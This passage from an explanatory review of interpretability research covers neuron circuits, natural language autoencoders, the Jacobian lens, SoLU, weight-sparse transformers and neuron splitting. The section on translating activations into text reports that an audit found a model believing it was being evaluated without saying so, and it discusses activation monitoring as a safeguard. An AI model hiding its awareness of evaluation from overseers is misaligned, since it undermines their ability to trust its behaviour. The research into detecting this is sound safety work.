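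| Group | Neurons | What some of the descriptions mention | Did steering change the top answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | capitals in English or in several languages; Washington, D.C. | yes |
| State | 6 | states in English or in several languages; statehood | no |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas | yes |
| Texas | 2 | – | yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | capitals | yes |
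| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" | yes |

The changes matched the groups' labels. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model still output a state capital, but of another state. One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a consistent effect across 50 questions of this kind. In most of them, changing its strength alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

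The "state" group is the exception. Perhaps other neurons carry the same information, or perhaps the model can get from Dallas to Texas without a separate representation of "state". The result does not distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that a group can have a high attribution score and a fitting description without controlling the answer.

The six groups match those of the earlier study. This is less surprising than it seems, because people chose the 23 neurons based on their descriptions and already knew which steps to expect. The diagram leaves out the other 234 neurons, which also had high scores. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

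The neurons in a small circuit need not be monosemantic. Suppose a neuron responds to plural nouns and to web addresses. Because none of the test sentences contains a web address, the neuron would signal only the plural in this task, and the method would rightly include it. Some neurons in the table are partly like this. The "Dallas" group contains a neuron mainly for Houston, and one of the neurons that help to produce "Austin" responds to words ending in "un". Each group has a clear role in this question, but its label would describe that neuron poorly in other contexts. The study is good evidence that few neurons matter for a given task, but only weak evidence about how many meanings each neuron has.

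*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the company Goodfire (2026), addressed that second question more directly. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model with gated neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the neurons' activations on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9%, which supports the curve detector study's assumption that strong activations matter most to later layers. The team then grouped each neuron's strong activations by which earlier components caused them and how later ones used them. Most neurons had only one such role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were polysemantic.

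Written descriptions of the neurons let another model judge with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would activate on a text. But the test compared activating text with random text, which is much easier to rule out than text that almost fits the description. Counting a neuron's roles instead of its topics also changes the standard, because a neuron that responds to two topics can have a single role if the network uses both in the same way.

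Cammarata led the work on curve detectors and used to believe in superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues, as a working hypothesis, that superposition was the wrong explanation for the mixed neurons of InceptionV1 and that learned dictionaries are unnecessary.

### Translating activations into text

While this dispute continued, two of the main teams behind dictionary research changed their aims. In December 2025, Smith and seven co-authors reported in the post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on problems with a direct practical use. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but it now favours work that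 can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to obtain. Another is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may no longer reveal a problem. Lindsey also mentions a growing need to investigate why models have misbehaved, and the answer often depends on what a model was representing when it acted. Neither detecting problems nor investigating misbehavior requires a list of what every neuron means.

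Anthropic's natural language autoencoders suit these aims better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) still reconstructs activations, but from text instead of a sparse list of coefficients. One language model, the verbaliser $V$, takes an activation $x$ from the residual stream and writes a description of it. A second, the reconstructor $R$, predicts the activation from the description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, and reinforcement learning trains them together to reduce the difference between $x$ and $R(V(x))$.

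Unlike a single direction, a description can cover any number of ideas and how they relate. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. However, the training rewards reconstruction and does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so, as with dictionaries, a good reconstruction does not prove that the explanation is correct. The reconstructor might rely on details of wording that a human reader would take to mean something else, so the researchers checked their main findings with independent methods.

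A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, translates a layer's activations into single tokens. It estimates how a small change in the layer affects the output, averages this over many positions in many texts, and uses the average as a fixed matrix for the layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations, fitting a matrix to each group, and combining the matrices with weights that mostly discard the groups with poor results. In their tests, the new version better revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning ("Texas" would be such a step in the Dallas question). They describe the result as preliminary.

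Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's activations directly. The team does not yet consider tools that translate activations into text reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

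## Training networks whose neurons are easier to read

Sparse dictionaries and tools that translate activations into text both start from a finished model. Some researchers have instead changed the architecture or the training to make the neurons easier to read. They have had some success, but the resulting models usually perform worse, need much more compute, or have mixed features that are harder to see.

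### Making neurons compete

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the nonlinear function in a transformer's MLP layers. A function like ReLU acts on each neuron separately, whereas theirs, called SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\cdot\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the total neuron $i$ computes from its inputs. The fraction is the softmax, which is largest for the neurons with the highest totals and sums to 1 over the layer.

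Suppose a layer has four neurons. SoLU turns the totals (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so a feature on a single neuron keeps about 95% of its strength. The vector (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length as (4, 0, 0, 0), but SoLU turns it into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is only a quarter as long. A feature spread over many neurons therefore loses most of its strength.

To test whether this made neurons more readable, the researchers compared 60 neurons from a SoLU model with 60 from an ordinary one at each of five sizes. For each neuron, a researcher spent a minute or two reading about 20 texts that strongly activated it, without knowing which model it came from. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of the SoLU neurons were interpretable, compared with about 35% of the ordinary ones.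 In the largest models, which had 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the difference was smaller, at 42% compared with 33%. The researchers did not know why, but perhaps the neurons of larger models represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer to recognise.

The researchers wrote in a note added later that they had become more pessimistic about relying on the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, especially for judging architectures that favour large activations.

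They were also worried about a second change they had made. On its own, SoLU made a model perform like an ordinary one 30–50% smaller. They recovered the lost performance by adding LayerNorm, a normalisation step that subtracts the mean of a list and divides by its standard deviation. But LayerNorm gives the same result for (0.4, 0.2, 0, 0.2) as for (4, 2, 0, 2), so it can enlarge a feature that SoLU has just shrunk. The softmax's denominator is the same for every neuron, so it cancels completely:

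$$\text{LN}\big(\text{SoLU}(x)\big) = \text{LN}\big(x\,e^{x}\big)$$

The competition therefore changes the pre-LayerNorm activations that the researchers inspected, but not what the rest of the model receives. Large activations still have an advantage after LayerNorm, but only because $x\,e^x$ grows faster than $x$.

Elhage and colleagues suspect that mixed features pass through SoLU as small activations, which LayerNorm then enlarges when no neuron is strongly active. One of them checked this by hand-sorting about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". He found that weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal, covered only one neuron, and was not blinded. If they are right, someone who studies only the SoLU activations could miss these features and believe they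 understand the whole layer.

### Removing most of the weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the connections between neurons instead. They trained transformers on Python code with AdamW, and after each step set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero.

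A neuron with only a few connections cannot read a concept spread over hundreds of entries of the residual stream. Limiting the number of connections also restricts how a layer can be rotated. In the earlier example of two features on two neurons, the unmixed directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) need two nonzero weights, while the same directions rotated by 45 degrees need four. Weight decay penalises both versions equally, but a limit on the number of nonzero weights favours the unmixed one.

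To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that still reached a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The program replaced everything outside the circuit with its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model (one without the limit on its weights) that predicted the training data equally well. Removing only the circuit made the sparse model much worse at the task.

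### How a sparse model closes a string

In Python, a piece of quoted text has to close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The sparse model chooses the closing mark with a circuit of 12 units and nine connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects quotes and has a positive activation for both kinds of opening mark. Another tells the two kinds apart, with a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks.

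An attention head in a later layer then carries the type to the end of the text. The head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, then averages those tokens' values, giving better matches more weight. The key comes from the quote detector, the value comes from the type neuron, and the query is roughly constant. Suppose the query is 5, and the key is 1 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens. The weights are proportional to $e^5 \approx 148$ for the mark and 1 for each of the others, so the mark gets 94% of the total. If the type neuron is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs about 0.94 or −0.94, and the sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

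Someone who looked only at the type neuron's highest activations would think it only detects double quotation marks and miss half of what it does, as can happen with gated neurons. The connections make its role clear. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, nine of which the circuit uses, so a person could check all 41.

Not all of the units have such a simple meaning outside the task. Across the full range of training data, one output of the attention head is positive inside double-quoted text, negative inside single-quoted text and close to zero elsewhere. But the researchers chose it as an especially clean example, and they report that some of the circuit's other units are not monosemantic on that data.

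A circuit for closing lists gives better evidence of understanding, because it led to a prediction that could have failed. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages the output of an open-bracket detector over the tokens so far and checks whether the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a nested list with two open brackets has an average of 0.2 and a flat list with one has 0.1, so the model gets both right. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average is only 0.05, so the model should write one closing bracket where two are needed. The complete model made this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also make the complete model write two closing brackets for a flat list by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before it.

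### Do the circuits describe the original model?

A small circuit that performs a task may not be the one the full model uses. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Jacob Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than dense ones on two of three tasks. On the third, predicting a full stop or a question mark, only some sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

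Drori then gave the search a nonsense task. After a sentence beginning such as "when Leo …", the correct next word was "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. The search still found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about ten units. Some units also changed meaning when the program removed the rest of the network. One unit distinguished questions from statements in the reduced model but not in the original.

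In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori ran the search only on sentences with one man and one woman, where choosing the opposite of the second person's gender also works. The search often found a circuit that used this rule and therefore failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The original model gave the right answer an average probability of 81% in those cases, so it must have been using a different method.

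Drori points out that these results are a problem for the search method, not for sparse training itself. Drori also set removed units to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits but perhaps less faithful ones. The bracket circuit is less vulnerable to this criticism because its prediction held for the complete model.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by studying one weight at a time on ordinary text. They set a weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program describing those places. To test the program, they restored the weight only where the program said it mattered. If $L_0$ is the original loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight and $L_f$ the loss after this partial restoration, then

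$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

For example, if removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004 and the partial restoration leaves 0.0001 of that increase, recovery is 0.75. A weight passed if recovery was at least 0.75, restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 0.25, and the program applied to no more than half of the text. The stricter version required the weight's average score to hold up reliably over ten new samples of text.

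| Model | Passed on the text used to write the description | Passed on new text | Passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. The first model was trained on code, where short rules about nearby tokens may work better than in English. Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models failed the stricter test, but the programs could describe only patterns in the tokens, not properties such as whether a phrase refers to a person.

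Even a neuron with a clear label can combine several functions. One neuron in the code model responds mainly to numbers. Each of its nine nonzero input weights got its own description, some for one-digit numbers and others for numbers with two or three digits.

### The price of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors multiply full blocks of numbers quickly, but they can't work this way when the nonzero weights are scattered. During training, many neurons also stop responding to any input. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls this inefficiency a "terrible cost", but he accepts it because sparse weights guarantee that units interact through only a few connections.

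Making a model easier to read can also make it less capable. When Gao and colleagues kept a model's size fixed and allowed fewer nonzero weights, its circuits became smaller but its predictions became worse. When they made the model wider and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, its circuits became smaller and its predictions improved. People found larger image models no easier to interpret, but those models had no such limit on their connections. Gao and colleagues still report difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

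Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models to match the most capable dense ones, so they also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, with "bridges" that translate activations in both directions. In part of the training, they joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of the other and trained the combination to make the same predictions as the dense model.

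With a bridge, a researcher can change a readable unit in the sparse model and apply the corresponding change to the dense one. If the unit's activation is $a$ and the desired value is $a'$, the change in the dense model's residual stream is

$$\Delta h = s\,(a'-a)\,g$$

where $g$ is the direction that the bridge assigns to the unit and $s$ sets the strength. In a four-layer dense model, changing the quote type from double to single steeply raised the probability of a single closing mark. In the other test, the unit tracked whether a line of code began with a word such as "while", which requires a colon at the end. Changing it made a colon more likely, but the effect was weaker.

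This evidence comes from only two tests, on units that the researchers picked by hand. The tests show that the dense model responds to these directions, but not that it computes its answer the same way as the sparse model. Each bridge is also a kind of sparse autoencoder, so it may translate well without having found the dense model's own features.

### Splitting neurons

Widening a network without adding connections can also improve its accuracy. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, 2025) took partly trained networks, replaced each neuron with two or more copies, and divided the neuron's inputs among the copies without overlap. They removed the smallest weights to keep the number of nonzero weights the same, then continued training.

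Suppose a neuron has to detect when inputs 1 to 4 are all on, or when inputs 5 to 8 are all on. With weights of 1 and a bias of −3, its activation is 1 when either group is complete, but also, wrongly, when two inputs from each group are on. Two neurons with the same bias, each connected to one group, avoid this mistake and still use only eight input weights in total.

In one experiment, a network with eight neurons was 78.7% accurate at detecting whether any of eight such groups was complete. Splitting each neuron in two raised accuracy to 99.4% when each group's inputs stayed together, and to 88.7% when the inputs were divided at random.

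Random splitting helps because it separates two groups more often than it breaks up one. Suppose each copy keeps each input with probability 1/2. A copy then has all four inputs of one group with probability 1/16, and all eight inputs of two groups with probability 1/256. Among 16 copies, the expected number that can detect the first group is 1, while the expected number with both groups complete is only 1/16. But by chance, some groups will have no copy with all their inputs, which may be why random splitting did worse.

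Splitting also improved small image classifiers, especially those with few neurons. In these classifiers, random splits did about as well as splits based on the network's weights, which suggests that the weight-based splits had not found the real features. The researchers measured how much the neurons' weights overlapped, not whether people could interpret the neurons, and they did not test transformers.

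*DUNE* (2026) presents a method for splitting a trained neuron into one new neuron per concept without changing the network's behaviour. The method assigns each incoming weight to the concepts that clearly depend on it most, or divides the weight equally among the concepts if none stands out.

### Which causes of mixing the changes remove

Splitting neurons provides the most direct evidence that a shortage of neurons causes harmful mixing, because it raised accuracy without adding nonzero weights. Giving the copies separate inputs also mattered, since networks with just as many neurons and nonzero weights generally did worse when the copies shared inputs.

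Some mixing of features within neurons seems to have little to do with a shortage of neurons. In the toy networks of *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, adding neurons beyond the number of features barely lowered the loss but still increased the number of monosemantic neurons. The mixing that disappeared had therefore barely raised the loss, as one would expect if features had ended up on the same neuron by accident.

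SoLU encourages features to line up with neurons but does not add neurons. The model's performance fell with SoLU, then recovered after Elhage and colleagues added LayerNorm, which made it possible for features to share neurons again. They regard this as circumstantial evidence that the model benefits from superposition. However, they originally added LayerNorm to improve training, which could explain some of the recovery.

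It is harder to tell what caused the improvement in weight-sparse models. Limiting connections discourages rotated and spread-out features, but it also removes connections that may be useful for other reasons, so the loss in ability does not measure how much the model had gained from mixing features. Even in these models, some concepts remained spread over several units. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may always be useful, or that their models were still too narrow, since they had thousands of units per layer while sparse autoencoders often have millions.
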